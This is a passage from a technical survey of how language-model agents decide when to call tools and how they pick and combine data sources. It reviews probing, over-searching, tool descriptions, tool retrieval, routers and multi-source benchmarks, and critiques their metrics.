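They also made the models follow the probe, forcing a tool call when the probe predicted one was needed and blocking calls otherwise. The table compares the resulting mismatch with that of an agent that never calls a tool.

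| Model and questions | Model's own decisions (%) | Never calling (%) | Following the probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 14.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5 | 26.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 40.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7 | 27.9 | 15.9 |

The figures for never calling a tool come from the full question sets and the others come from the test portion, so small differences between them mean little. Most of Qwen3-8B's improvement on arithmetic could have come from blocking calls indiscriminately. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence that the probe can tell which questions need a tool.

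Sun and colleagues found a similar signal in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. In 89% to 96% of pairs, their probes scored a task that needed a tool higher than one that didn't. They used the probe to write the first sentence of the model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question." This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. Because they measured accuracy as well as calls, this is the best evidence that the signal is useful in practice.

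### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that the model's failures can be predicted from its hidden states. To conclude that the model recognizes its need for a tool, one also has to rule out simpler explanations.

The probe may be detecting the question's difficulty from its wording. Arithmetic is harder with longer sums and larger numbers, and the hidden states inevitably contain information about the prompt. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is why their probe did better on arithmetic than on factual questions, whose wording gives little clue to their difficulty. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports the same problem with probes for a different decision, whether an agent should ask the user or act. Those probes did well above chance at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, but changing the hidden state along the probe's direction affected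 behavior only at later layers. Sun and colleagues' probes still worked among tasks of the same difficulty level, which counts against the probes detecting only difficulty, although each level mixed many kinds of task.

The tracing result also adds little information, because it mostly restates the error rates of the probe and the model. The probe was trained on the correct labels, so it was bound to do better than a model that had no such training. On arithmetic, the probe was wrong on 9.4% of the questions and Qwen3-8B's decisions were wrong on 41.6%. Even if the model was wrong every time the probe was, the probe must have been right and the model wrong on at least 32.2% of the questions. The tracing places the fault between recognition and action only if we assume that the probe measures the model's own recognition.

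Experiments that change a model's hidden state can show what causes a tool call. When Cheng and colleagues pushed the hidden state along the direction of the action probe, they reversed between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions. They didn't do the same for the necessity probe, because no output directly shows whether a model believes it needs a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) also identifies a direction that controls the decision. It reports that the agent's prompt creates a default to call a tool, and traces the direction to the suppression of that default. A model could then overuse tools because it fails to suppress the default, even if it has no estimate of its own ability.

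Asking a model whether it needs a tool works badly. When Cheng and colleagues put this to models as a yes-or-no question, the answers correlated only weakly with actual need (0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic, where 1 is perfect agreement). Llama-3.1-8B answered that it needed no tool for any of the factual questions. Asking also reversed the models' decisions about whether to call a tool on 18% to 49% of questions.

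The main experiment used four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so its percentages are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Cheng and colleagues found the same perpendicular directions in a 70-billion-parameter model but gave no mismatch rates for it.

### Searching when there is no answer

Some questions have no answer that a search could find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Some ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential, like whether "Georgia" means the country or the state. The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which includes saying that nobody knows or asking for clarification. The paper tests nine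 models on the full set, with and without a Wikipedia search tool, allowing up to ten searches per question.

Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable ones, correct abstentions fell from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models correctly abstained an average of 52.7% of the time without search and 50.2% with it, so the harm was slight for most models. Even without search, those eight answered about half of the unanswerable questions, which is a larger problem.

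Correct abstention varied greatly with what the search returned. When some retrieved documents indicated that the question had no answer and none suggested an answer, six models abstained correctly 89% to 99% of the time. When some suggested an answer and none indicated that there wasn't one, the models did so 16% to 20% of the time. The two cases involved different questions, so some may have been easier to recognize as unanswerable. Adding documents of the first kind to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search seldom returned them.

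Earlier turns in a conversation also affected how often GPT-4o-mini abstained. It abstained less often on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, and its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones. Xie and colleagues report this test for no other model.

### Tokens Per Correctness

To compare these gains and losses with their cost, Xie and colleagues use a measure called Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

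TPC = total cost / number of correct responses

The cost of one question is *g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*, where *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads, and *s* the number of searches. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. Suppose an agent answers ten questions without searching, then answers them again with one search each.

| | No search | One search per question |
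|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per question | 200 | 300 |
| Tokens read per question | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cost per question | 200 + 25 = 225 | 300 + 500 + 500 = 1,300 |
| Correct responses out of ten | 5 | 6 |
| TPC | 2,250 / 5 = 450 | 13,000 / 6 ≈ 2,167 |

The one additional correct response took 13,000 − 2,250 = 10,750 token equivalents. Whether that is too much depends on what a correct answer is worth. Xie and colleagues treat a rise in TPC as a sign of over-searching, but TPC rises whenever the number of token equivalents grows faster than the number of correct responses, even if the searches were worthwhile.

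The weight of 500 on searches also looks too low. Xie and colleagues base it on a price of $5 per 1,000 searches and GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. A weight of 500 would fit a model priced at $10 per million output tokens.

In tests, search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765. When six models searched a noisy collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia, they made up for most of the loss in quality by doing more work. Their TPC rose 3.6-fold, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.3 points and abstention hardly changed.

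Adding a few examples of proper abstention to the six models' prompts raised correct abstentions from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered TPC from 733 to 584, but it also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points.

### Facts that may have changed, and answers that need a source

Cheng and colleagues' definition works well for arithmetic, where the correct answer never changes and is all the user wants, but it is harder to apply to other questions.

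Suppose an employee asks for the current sales tax rate in a country where the company sells its products. The model learned a rate of 20% in training and gives it in all ten runs. If the rate is still 20%, a search is unnecessary under the definition. But this classification depends on the rate being unchanged, which the model couldn't confirm when it decided whether to search, so checking would have been sensible.

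A better rule for this case compares the expected benefit of a call with its cost. Let *q* be the probability that the model's own answer is wrong, *r* the probability that the tool would correct it, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of the call. Then the model should call the tool if

*q* · *r* · *L* > *c*

If there is a 2% chance that the rate has changed, a search has a 90% chance of finding the new one, and a wrong invoice costs €50, the expected benefit of searching is 0.02 × 0.9 × €50 = €0.90. That justifies a search costing one cent. The rule leaves out the expected loss from a bad search result replacing a correct answer, which would have to be subtracted from the benefit.

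Current models seem to judge the passage of time poorly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compares models' decisions with people's preferences about whether to call a tool again after some time has passed. Even with timestamps in the conversation, no model scored above 65% on a normalized measure of agreement. Models sometimes relied on stale results or repeated calls needlessly.

Even if the model gives the correct tax rate every time, it must search when the user needs a citation. Without a search it has no document to cite, and a reference written from memory may be invented. The definition covers this case if a run counts as successful only when it gives a correct answer with a source that the model has retrieved. Every run without tools then fails, so the tool is necessary. Training that rewards only correct answers misses this requirement. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang,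 Lv and colleagues) makes this criticism of common rewards for search agents and proposes rewards that take citations into account.

Unanswerable questions cause the opposite error. If a model names a winner of the 2030 World Cup in one run out of ten, it fails the test, so the definition counts a search as necessary even though no search can find the answer. *To Call or Not to Call* compares runs with and without the tool, which would avoid this mistake.

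### Training the decision

Rewarding agents for correct answers during training tends to make them search more, and some of the added searches are unnecessary. *To Search or Not to Search* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-7B, using the Search-R1 training method and questions from Natural Questions, most of which need only one lookup. The average number of searches per question rose from 1.1 to 2.0. Over-searching rose from 13% to 33%, while under-searching fell from 77% to 52%.

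To find over-searching, they went back to each point where the agent had searched and told it to answer without searching. If that answer was correct, the search had been unnecessary. Over-searching was most common at the first step, before the agent had retrieved anything, which is also where Cheng and colleagues measured overuse. Their test for under-searching was cruder: they counted every wrong final answer as under-searching, even if no further search could have helped.

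They then turned these errors into 20,000 training pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected version. When the error was an unnecessary search, the preferred version answered at once and the rejected version searched. When the error was a wrong answer, the preferred version searched again. Training raised the probability of the preferred versions relative to the rejected ones. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions.

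| Training | Exact match (%) | Searches per question | Over-search (%) | Under-search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 38.1 | 2.01 | 32.8 | 52.1 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 39.4 | 1.90 | 30.8 | 51.8 |
| Over-search pairs only | 39.2 | 1.76 | 28.8 | 53.6 |
| Under-search pairs only | 38.7 | 2.22 | 35.8 | 44.1 |

Training on both kinds of pairs improved every measure, but only slightly. Training on only one kind reduced one type of error and increased the other, much as the prompts did in Sun and colleagues' tests. This suggests that the training mostly changed how readily the agent searched and did little to improve its judgment of when to search. With under-search pairs alone, wrong final answers fell by 8 points but exact match rose by only 0.6, so most of the eliminated wrong answers did not become correct.

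## How a controller chooses a data source

Once the controller decides to look something up, it has to pick a tool. In the simplest agents, the context contains descriptions of all the tools, and the model picks one by writing its name.

### Choosing from descriptions

With the descriptions, the question and the earlier steps in its context, the model usually writes a thought, then a tool's name, then the arguments. Choosing a source therefore comes down to a few choices between tokens. Suppose the kettle agent's tools are `search_web`, `search_contracts` and `query_sales`, and each name splits into two tokens at the underscore. Then

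P(search_contracts) = P(search | context) × P(_contracts | context, search)

If the model assigns "search" a probability of 0.7 and then assigns "_contracts" 0.8, the probability of choosing the contract store is 0.56, the web 0.14 and the sales database 0.3. The arguments come after the tool name, so the model picks a source before it writes the query.

Before the first result arrives, the model can base its choice only on the descriptions. Here are two of the company's sources, each with a vague and a precise description.

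| | Contract store | Sales database |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | `search_documents`: Searches company documents. Argument: a query. | `query_data`: Queries company data. Argument: a query. |
| Precise | `search_contracts`: Full text of supply agreements, price lists and amendments. Shows what the company pays each supplier, and from what date. Contains no sales figures. Argument: search text. | `query_sales`: One table of customer orders, with product, date, units and the price charged to the customer. Doesn't record suppliers or purchase prices. Argument: an SQL statement. |

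Suppose the agent has found that Norvik supplies the K40 and that the recall was on 12 March, and must now look up Norvik's prices before and after that date. With the vague descriptions, both tools fit, since a price is data and a price list is a document. If the model picks `query_data`, it will find a price column, see that the K40 cost customers the same in February and July, and conclude that the supplier didn't raise its prices. The precise descriptions distinguish the two sources with the phrases "what the company pays each supplier" and "price charged to the customer". Stating what each source lacks also helps, because it rules out a source that would otherwise look plausible.

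Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives similar advice. Its bad example is a tool named `query_db_orders` with the description "Execute order query". The improved version lists the filters (date range, status, total amount) and what the tool returns.

Experiments provide evidence that the wording of tool descriptions affects which tool a model chooses. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) measured how often models picked a tool with more access rights than the task needed. Adding each tool's level of access and its cost to the description lowered that rate by 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B, 12.5 for Kimi K2.5 and 3.3 for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate started at 1.5% and didn't measurably change. In *JTPRO* (2026), optimizing the tool descriptions and the agent's instructions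 together raised GPT-5's rate of correct selection among 500 tools from 73.0% to 82.3%, though some of that gain may come from the instructions. Models also have biases among equally suitable tools, so descriptions don't explain every choice.

### How accuracy changes with the number of tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by Anthropic, lets programs called servers offer tools to any compatible agent. Each server lists its tools' names, descriptions and arguments in a common format, so a developer can connect a new data source without building a custom integration.

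By April 2025, one public directory listed over 4,400 servers (Gan and Sun, 2025, *RAG-MCP*). An agent that connects to several of them gets tool descriptions written by different authors, who had no reason to make their tools easy to tell apart. These descriptions also take up space in the model's context. In Anthropic's example, five servers with 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked anything.

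Anthropic's *Tool search tool* states that selection gets worse at 30 to 50 tools, but gives no data for the threshold. Gan and Sun reported a similar pattern in a stress test with 20 web-search tasks, in which one server was right and the rest were distractors. Success was above 90% when the right server was among the first 30 or so, and most attempts failed beyond about 100. The test is hard to interpret because the model reads every description in the set-up, yet the paper attributes the failures to the retriever that is supposed to shorten the list. The largest pools must also have contained repeats, since they had 11,100 entries from a directory of about 4,400.

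RAG-MCP's best-known result is that retrieving a single tool description raised correct selection from 13.6% to 43.1%. The baseline prompt supposedly held all the descriptions, but it averaged only 2,134 tokens, enough for perhaps ten typical ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about large catalogues.

Newer measurements show smaller losses. In *JTPRO*, doubling the catalogue from 500 to 1,000 tools lowered GPT-5's unoptimized accuracy from 73.0% to 67.7%, and GPT-4o mini's from 63.8% to 61.1%. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), models using ordinary tool calls scored an average of 2.3 points lower when shown 128 tools than when shown only the relevant ones. Each condition had only 31 test items, so this average drop is less than one item.

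The type of extra tool may explain the difference. The decoys in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* came from unrelated domains, and a model looking for a currency converter can easily ignore a tool for booking flights. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes a harder case, where a larger library has more near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different input assumptions. If the difference is due to similarity, an agent with only three data sources can still have trouble choosing when two of them hold prices.

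Shortening the list can also leave out the right tool. *TRACER* (2026) showed four models 5 tools out of 128, and three of the models chose better than with the full list, GPT-5.4 by 4.7 points. On a banking test, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 scored 3.4 and 2.1 points higher with the full list than with the best shortened version.

### Ranking sources by similarity

The problem of choosing among sources predates language models and arises in federated search, where a program passes a user's query to several independent search engines and merges the results. Querying every engine wastes effort, so the program first picks a few, a step called resource selection. Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) write in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* that these engines are often uncooperative, and that classical methods estimated what each one held from statistics about its collection or a sample of its documents.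 Many current methods lack such evidence and have only a description of each source.

The cheapest current method reuses the embedding search from document stores, with tool descriptions in place of documents. It scores each description against the question by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *b*) = (*q* · *b*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *q* and *b* are the lists of numbers the embedding model produces for the question and the description. The controller then receives only the few tools with the highest scores. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), the top-ranked of 121 tools was the right one 92.1% of the time. The ranking took less than 91 milliseconds and cut the tokens used for descriptions by over 99%.

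Results on larger and more varied collections are much worse. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolRet, a benchmark with about 7,600 requests and 43,000 tools. The best embedding model scored 33.8 on nDCG@10, which reaches 100 when the right tools are at the top of the first ten results. One reason is that requests and tool descriptions share few words. Their average overlap was 0.06 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, compared with 0.27 in a standard set of retrieval tests.

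Adding a sentence about the kind of tool required raised the best model's score to 42.7, but GPT-4o had been shown the correct tools when it wrote those sentences, so they contained hints. On the other hand, the benchmark probably counts some good results as errors, because it merges over 30 datasets and accepts only the tools listed in the request's source dataset, even if another dataset has an equivalent.

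Requests that need several tools are harder still. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured how often the top 16 results contained every tool a request needed. The test used AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps and had 456 functions in this test, and MCP-Bench, which has 257 tools from real MCP servers.

| Method | Model calls per request | AppWorld, complete (%) | MCP-Bench, complete (%) |
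|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0 | 2.0 | 27.2 |
| Model splits the request, then embedding similarity | 1 | 3.5 | 35.9 |
| Model explores a hierarchy of tools | 31 to 38 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| Ranker trained on requests for these same tools | 0 | 32.8 | 58.3 |

The hierarchy took about five minutes per request, and the trained ranker needed 75 to 90 labeled requests for each collection.

Zhang then gave an agent the trained ranker's top 16 tools for each of 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the 16 included every tool needed, and on 2 of the other 39. Those 39 might have been harder, so Zhang also ran them with exactly the right tools. The agent succeeded on 26, so missing tools had caused most of the failures.

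The model exploring a hierarchy usually found the function the request named but missed the ones that supplied its inputs. The kettle question could lead an agent to make the same mistake, because its wording points to the contract store but the agent must query the sales database first.

### Reading the whole catalogue

*OmniRetrieval* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that embeddings can rank unlike sources. First, source descriptions come in different forms. A database has a schema listing tables and columns, a graph has a list of relation types, and a document collection has a few sentences about its topics. A single embedding model can't represent all of these without losing information. Second, whether a source can answer a question often depends on a detail, such as one table name, which a similarity score for the whole description may not reflect.

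In one approach, a long-context model reads all the source descriptions together with the question and returns up to three candidate sources, best first. The same model then writes a query for each candidate in that source's own language, such as SQL for a database. Software runs the queries, and the model reads the results and keeps the relevant ones, so it doesn't have to choose a source until it has seen what each one returned.

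The test covered 309 sources and 300 questions from each of 13 datasets, with five models. Averaged over the models, the method ended with the right source for 65.7% of questions, compared with 61.7% when the model picked a single source at the start. Retrieval accuracy, which compares the results with the reference, rose from 40.0% to 44.3%. It would have been 61.9% if the correct source had been supplied every time, which means that much of the remaining loss came from writing and running the queries.

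The results for GPT-5.4 show where the selection errors came from. In the third column, the model already had the source type and only needed to choose a source of that type.

| Questions written for | Sources of that type | Right source, type known (%) | Right source, one pick from all 309 (%) | Right source, up to three candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document collections | 7 | 86.0 | 78.3 | 75.3 |
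| SQL databases | 286 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Wikidata, a knowledge graph | 1 | 99.7 | 55.2 | 66.7 |
| Other graphs | 15 | 79.7 | 69.0 | 71.3 |

For SQL questions, the difficulty was almost entirely in picking one database out of 286. Letting the model also choose other types of source lowered the score by only two points. For Wikidata questions, the difficulty was in choosing the type of source, and the model often chose a different type. Many of those choices weren't really mistakes, because Wikipedia text contains much of the same information. A judge model accepted 51% of the answers that document search gave to Wikidata questions, but the source-selection score counts all of those choices as wrong.

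Longer lists of candidates have diminishing returns. With the open model Qwen-3.5 27B, raising the limit from three sources to ten improved the overall result, but when there were several candidates and one was right, the share of cases in which the model picked it fell from 67.5% to 62.8%.

Baek and colleagues' doubts about embeddings are mostly untested. In their one comparison, they embedded the contents of a reduced set of sources (passages, rows and relations) in a single index. This led to the right source 31.0% of the time, compared with 68.6% for their method with the same language model. But their argument is about ranking source descriptions, which the comparison didn't test. They also used a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which scored 16.3 on ToolRet, less than half the best model's score.

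The main drawback of this approach is the amount of text the model has to process. Zhang counted about 59,000 tokens in the descriptions of MCP-Bench's 257 tools. Prompt caching reduces the work of processing the descriptions repeatedly, as long as the catalogue stays the same.

### A small trained router

A router is a separate model that only picks sources. Kondapalli and colleagues trained one with 0.6 billion parameters to choose among 11 search services, covering areas such as finance, patents and genomics. It outputs keywords, a date range and a single number that encodes the chosen services. The number is the sum of the chosen services' values, which are 1 for the web, 2 for academic papers, 4 for finance and so on, so 3 means the web and academic papers.

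Training had two stages. First, the router learned to reproduce labels for 56,000 queries, most of them agreed on by three large models. After this stage it matched the labels 89.4% of the time. But a label reflects only the topic of the query, and a service on the right topic may still return poor results. In the second stage, the router chose services for 11,000 queries, software ran the searches, and reinforcement learning used this reward:

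*R* = λ₁ · *R*(choice) + λ₂ · *R*(results), with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1 and λ₁ > λ₂

*R*(choice) measures how well the services, keywords and dates suit the query, and *R*(results) is a judge model's rating of the results. The router learns from what each source returns, much as federated search uses sampled documents. For example, the router sent a query about a protein's structure to academic papers, while two larger models, Amazon Nova Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, sent it to genomics.

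The router took 120 milliseconds on average, compared with 684 for Nova Lite and 2,457 for Haiku. Its mean nDCG@10 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.771, compared with 0.594 for Nova Lite and 0.552 for Haiku.

That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kondapalli and colleagues compared each ranking with the best possible order of the same results. Ten results that are all marginally relevant get a perfect 1.0. Two results rated 2 and 3 out of 3, in that order, get (2 + 3/1.585) / (3 + 2/1.585) ≈ 0.91, although both are more relevant. A list with nothing relevant gets 0. The medians were close (0.960, 0.926 and 0.929), so the difference in means probably reflects how often each router's searches found nothing relevant. Fewer failed searches would still be a real advantage, but Kondapalli and colleagues give no retrieval score for the router after the first stage alone, so the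 experiment doesn't show how much the feedback from results added.

A router trained this way can't use a twelfth service without more training. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) avoids that limit with a 4-billion-parameter model that reads each candidate tool's description and predicts whether the task needs it. With 42 tools, it forwarded an average of 2.8 per task and included every necessary tool for all 79 development tasks. It included every necessary tool for 65% of tasks with 200 tools and 44% with 2,000. An embedding search had first narrowed the catalogue to 22 to 30 candidates, and the router couldn't recover a tool that this search had dropped.

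### Searching for tools on demand

The controller can also look for tools itself when it needs them. *MCP-Zero* (2025) lets the model request tools repeatedly as it works, and Anthropic now offers a version for up to 10,000 tools:

1. The developer sends every tool description but marks most of them as deferred. The context starts with only the search tool and a few tools in frequent use.
2. The model writes a search, as keywords or as a text pattern.
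3. Anthropic's software matches it against the tools' names, descriptions and arguments, and returns up to five tools by default.
4. The full descriptions of those tools enter the context, and the model picks one and calls it.

Tool search adds the new descriptions after the existing text, so the cached part of the context stays valid. In Anthropic's internal tests, it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic doesn't state how many tools the tests involved. The gain was much smaller for the newer model, which was already more accurate with the full list, and both models are now old. Anthropic recommends the ordinary method for fewer than ten tools, so the kettle agent doesn't need tool search.

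Searching for tools adds new ways to fail. If the model's keywords don't match a tool's description, the model won't find the tool, and a search with no matches returns an empty list without an error. The model may also not search at all. *Lomekwi* (2026) found that mid-sized models often gave up looking for tools and attempted tasks they couldn't do without them. Small models searched because they had to, and large ones as a precaution. *Lomekwi* attributes this pattern to overconfidence, based on call counts and transcripts.

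Larger catalogues also make searching harder. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) reports that recall fell as a collection grew from 1,000 to 47,000 functions, whether the system searched for tools before or after planning. Repeated searches help. In *ToolSearcher*, a small model that could search several times scored an F1 of 0.573 with 4,000 tools and 0.520 with 8,000, compared with 0.496 and 0.415 for a single retrieval. Reinforcement learning raised the repeated-search scores to 0.690 and 0.643.

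### Choosing again after a result

An agent in a loop can use what earlier calls returned to choose the next source. Once the sales database has returned "K40", the next need is "who supplies the K40?", which matches the contract store's description far better than the original question did. The loop turns a request that needs several tools into several requests that need one each, and Zhang's figures for ToolRet suggest how much this could help. The top ten retrieved tools included the right one 58% to 67% of the time when a request needed one tool, but included all the right ones 8% to 17% of the time when it needed four or more.

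The controller can also inspect a source before relying on it, for example by listing a database's columns or running a small test query, and it can learn from results. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) prompts an agent with several similar search tools to try different ones when it can't tell them apart, and to consider which ones gave poor results before. It also prompts a model to compare the results and write down what distinguishes each tool, which gives later runs a better description than the original.

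Trying sources in turn can take fewer calls than querying several at once, as *OmniRetrieval* does. Suppose the controller's first choice is right 60% of the time, its second 20% and its third 10%. Querying all three always takes three calls. Trying them in order and stopping at the first good result takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 calls on average. The last term includes the 10% of cases in which all three fail. The benchmark DSABench compares one-shot and iterative routing.

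The saving depends on the controller recognizing a bad result, which is easy with an empty list but hard with a plausible wrong number, such as the price customers paid for the K40.

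## Combining several sources

To answer the kettle question, the agent has to pick a good tool at each step, find every source the answer depends on, and put the result of one query into the next. Sometimes it also has to recognize that only the user can say which source is right.

### Independent facts, passed values and ambiguous requests

Some questions need independent facts from several sources. "How many K40s did we sell last year, and has there been a recall?" takes one query to the sales database and one web search. Neither uses the other's result, so the order doesn't matter, and the main risk is that the agent leaves one out.

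For other questions, the agent has to use a value from one source in its query to the next. For example, it may need "K40" from the sales database to look up the supplier. If the first result is wrong, the second query will be about the wrong product.

A request can also be ambiguous, and the right source then depends on what the user meant. "Did the price of the K40 go up after the recall?" could refer to the price customers pay or the price Norvik charges, which are in different sources. The agent can't find out by searching which one the employee means, so it has to ask, guess or answer both questions.

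*ParaAgent* (2026), a paper on running tool calls in parallel, treats one call as dependent on an earlier one only in two cases. Either the later call needs a value that the user didn't give and that only the earlier call can supply, or it needs something that the earlier call creates or changes. Calls that merely tend to happen in a certain order don't qualify. In the original question, the search for the K40's supplier therefore depends on the sales database lookup, but it wouldn't if the employee had typed "K40" in the request.

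### The DSABench tasks

*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) tests all three needs with 815 tasks built from existing sets of database questions. Each task comes with a catalogue of 11 to 166 databases, 66 on average, and needs one to eight of them. The agent can search the catalogue and inspect descriptions of the databases, but it sees code names instead of their real names. It is not shown the correct sources, queries or task type.

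| Task type | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single-target | 92 | Find the one database that holds the answer |
| Parallel | 305 | Find several databases and query each independently |
| Sequential | 22 | Put a result from one database into a query to another |
| Exploratory | 291 | Work out from an indirect request which databases can contribute |
| Interactive | 105 | Work out which of two databases the user means |

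In one Sequential task, the user asks what types of vocals are in the song that shares its title with a film. The user describes the film only by its rental fee and the number of copies in stock. The agent has to find the title, *Badlands*, in a film database and then look it up in a music database.

There are four main measures:

- **RA-Set** is the share of tasks for which the agent chose exactly the required databases. One missing or unnecessary database counts as a failure.
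- **RA-Graph** also requires the correct task type and the correct dependencies between queries.
- **EA-Micro** is the share of all required queries, pooled across tasks, that returned the correct result.
- **Route+Exec-Graph** is the share of tasks in which the whole workflow succeeded.

For one task, the last measure is a product:

success = *g* · *t* · *h*

Here *g* is 1 if the task passes RA-Graph, *t* is 1 if every required query returns the correct result, and *h* is 1 if the agent planned a valid order for dependent queries (it is always 1 for other tasks). Each is otherwise 0, so a single failure makes the product 0. Each Interactive task counts as two half tasks, one for each possible meaning. None of the measures covers the quality of a final written answer.

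### Why finding most of the sources is not enough

If a question needs *n* sources and the agent finds each one independently with probability *p*, it finds all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.84, that probability is about 59% for three sources and 42% for five.

The search tool in DSABench shows a similar gap. For Parallel tasks, its top ten results included 83.8% of the required databases on average, but included all of them for only 61.0% of tasks. The second figure is complete-set coverage, which Zhang measured for tools. It falls quickly as tasks need more sources.

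| Databases required | Share of them found (%) | Tasks with all found (%) | Expected if finds were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| 2–3 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 46–59 |
| 4–5 | 79.8 | 40.8 | 32–41 |
| 6 or more | 61.5 | 3.9 | 2–5 |

The simple formula fits the larger tasks well. On tasks with two or three databases, the search does better than the formula predicts, which means the misses cluster, with the search finding everything for some tasks and little for others. These figures describe one search per task, and an agent that searches again can find what the first search missed.

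An agent that has consulted most, but not all, of the sources it needs may still write a confident answer. If the kettle agent queries the sales database and the contract store but never searches the web, it will have Norvik's prices for January and June. But it won't have the date of the March recall, so it can't determine whether the increase came before or after the recall.

### How often agents found the whole set

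Luo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing databases, using seven models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the one-shot method, software searches the catalogue, and the model then makes a single decision. The ReAct agent searches and inspects databases in a loop. Hermes, the team's own method, also works in a loop, but it prompts the model to split the request into separate needs and find the smallest set of databases that covers them. The table gives averages over the seven models. The last column is the share of tasks where the agent submitted an answer in the required form.

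| Method | Exact set (%) | Exact set and structure (%) | Valid submission (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot choice | 21.88 | 15.53 | 75.6 |
| ReAct | 41.03 | 25.38 | 81.3 |
| Hermes | 53.52 | 29.84 | 97.4 |

These results don't establish that the loop itself caused the improvement, because the methods had unequal evidence and computation. The one-shot method inspected at most three databases before it decided, although some tasks need eight, while ReAct and Hermes had up to 30 turns. Luo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive.

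Another of their methods also made a single decision, but after inspecting up to ten databases. It found the exact set for 21.7% of tasks, so reading more results from one fixed search didn't help. This suggests that the loops gained from being able to search again, but they also used far more model calls, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Most of Hermes's 12-point lead over ReAct comes from ReAct's failure to submit a valid answer for almost a fifth of the tasks. Among valid submissions, ReAct was right about 50% of the time and Hermes about 55%. ReAct may have failed to submit on harder tasks, which would inflate its 50%. But Hermes was also prompted to submit by turn 24 and keep the last six turns for corrections, and a plain ReAct agent might benefit from the same deadline.

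Even Hermes missed an average of 26% of the required databases, while 15% of those it chose were unnecessary.

Failures to pass values between queries can't explain most of the drop from 53.52% to 29.84% when structure counts. In a later run with Hermes, Claude Opus 5 chose the right databases for 482.5 tasks and also got the structure right for 282. Only 22 tasks in the benchmark have a dependency between queries, so in nearly all of the 200.5 lost tasks the model must have given the wrong task type or invented a dependency. A wrong type may not matter in practice. The Exploratory example that Luo and colleagues give needs six independent queries, so an agent that called it Parallel could run the same six queries and still be marked wrong on structure.

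### Passing a value from one source to the next

DSABench has too few Sequential tasks to show much about values passed between queries. Each model had the right databases for 19 or 20 of these tasks. On those, the models put the queries in a valid order 88% to 100% of the time but completed only 4% to 9% of the workflows. Giving the models the correct order didn't help.

*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) has much more evidence. Its benchmark, HybridDeepResearch, contains 380 questions that need both SQL and web search. In 203 of them, the agent gets a name from the database and uses it in a web search. In 58, it finds a name on the web and uses it in a database query. In the other 119, each source gives a list of candidates, and the answer is the one on both lists. The table gives a single agent's success rate, averaged over two attempts for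 Claude and GPT-5 and eight for GLM-5.2.

| Model | Database, then web (%) | Web, then database (%) | Independent lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 29.3 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 64.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.6 | 13.2 | 66.7 |

Every model did much better with independent lists. Part of that advantage may come from guessing. In one example, the web clues fit only Finland and Estonia, so an agent that never opened the database would have an even chance of guessing right. When the database comes last, the agent's query has to return the same table as the reference query.

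The failures in the paper also have several causes. One was a failure to carry a value forward. The agent correctly got Malta from the database, but lost track of it during the web search and answered "Schnitzel" instead of "powidl". In another, the agent correctly found Monaco on the web but used the wrong formula in its SQL.

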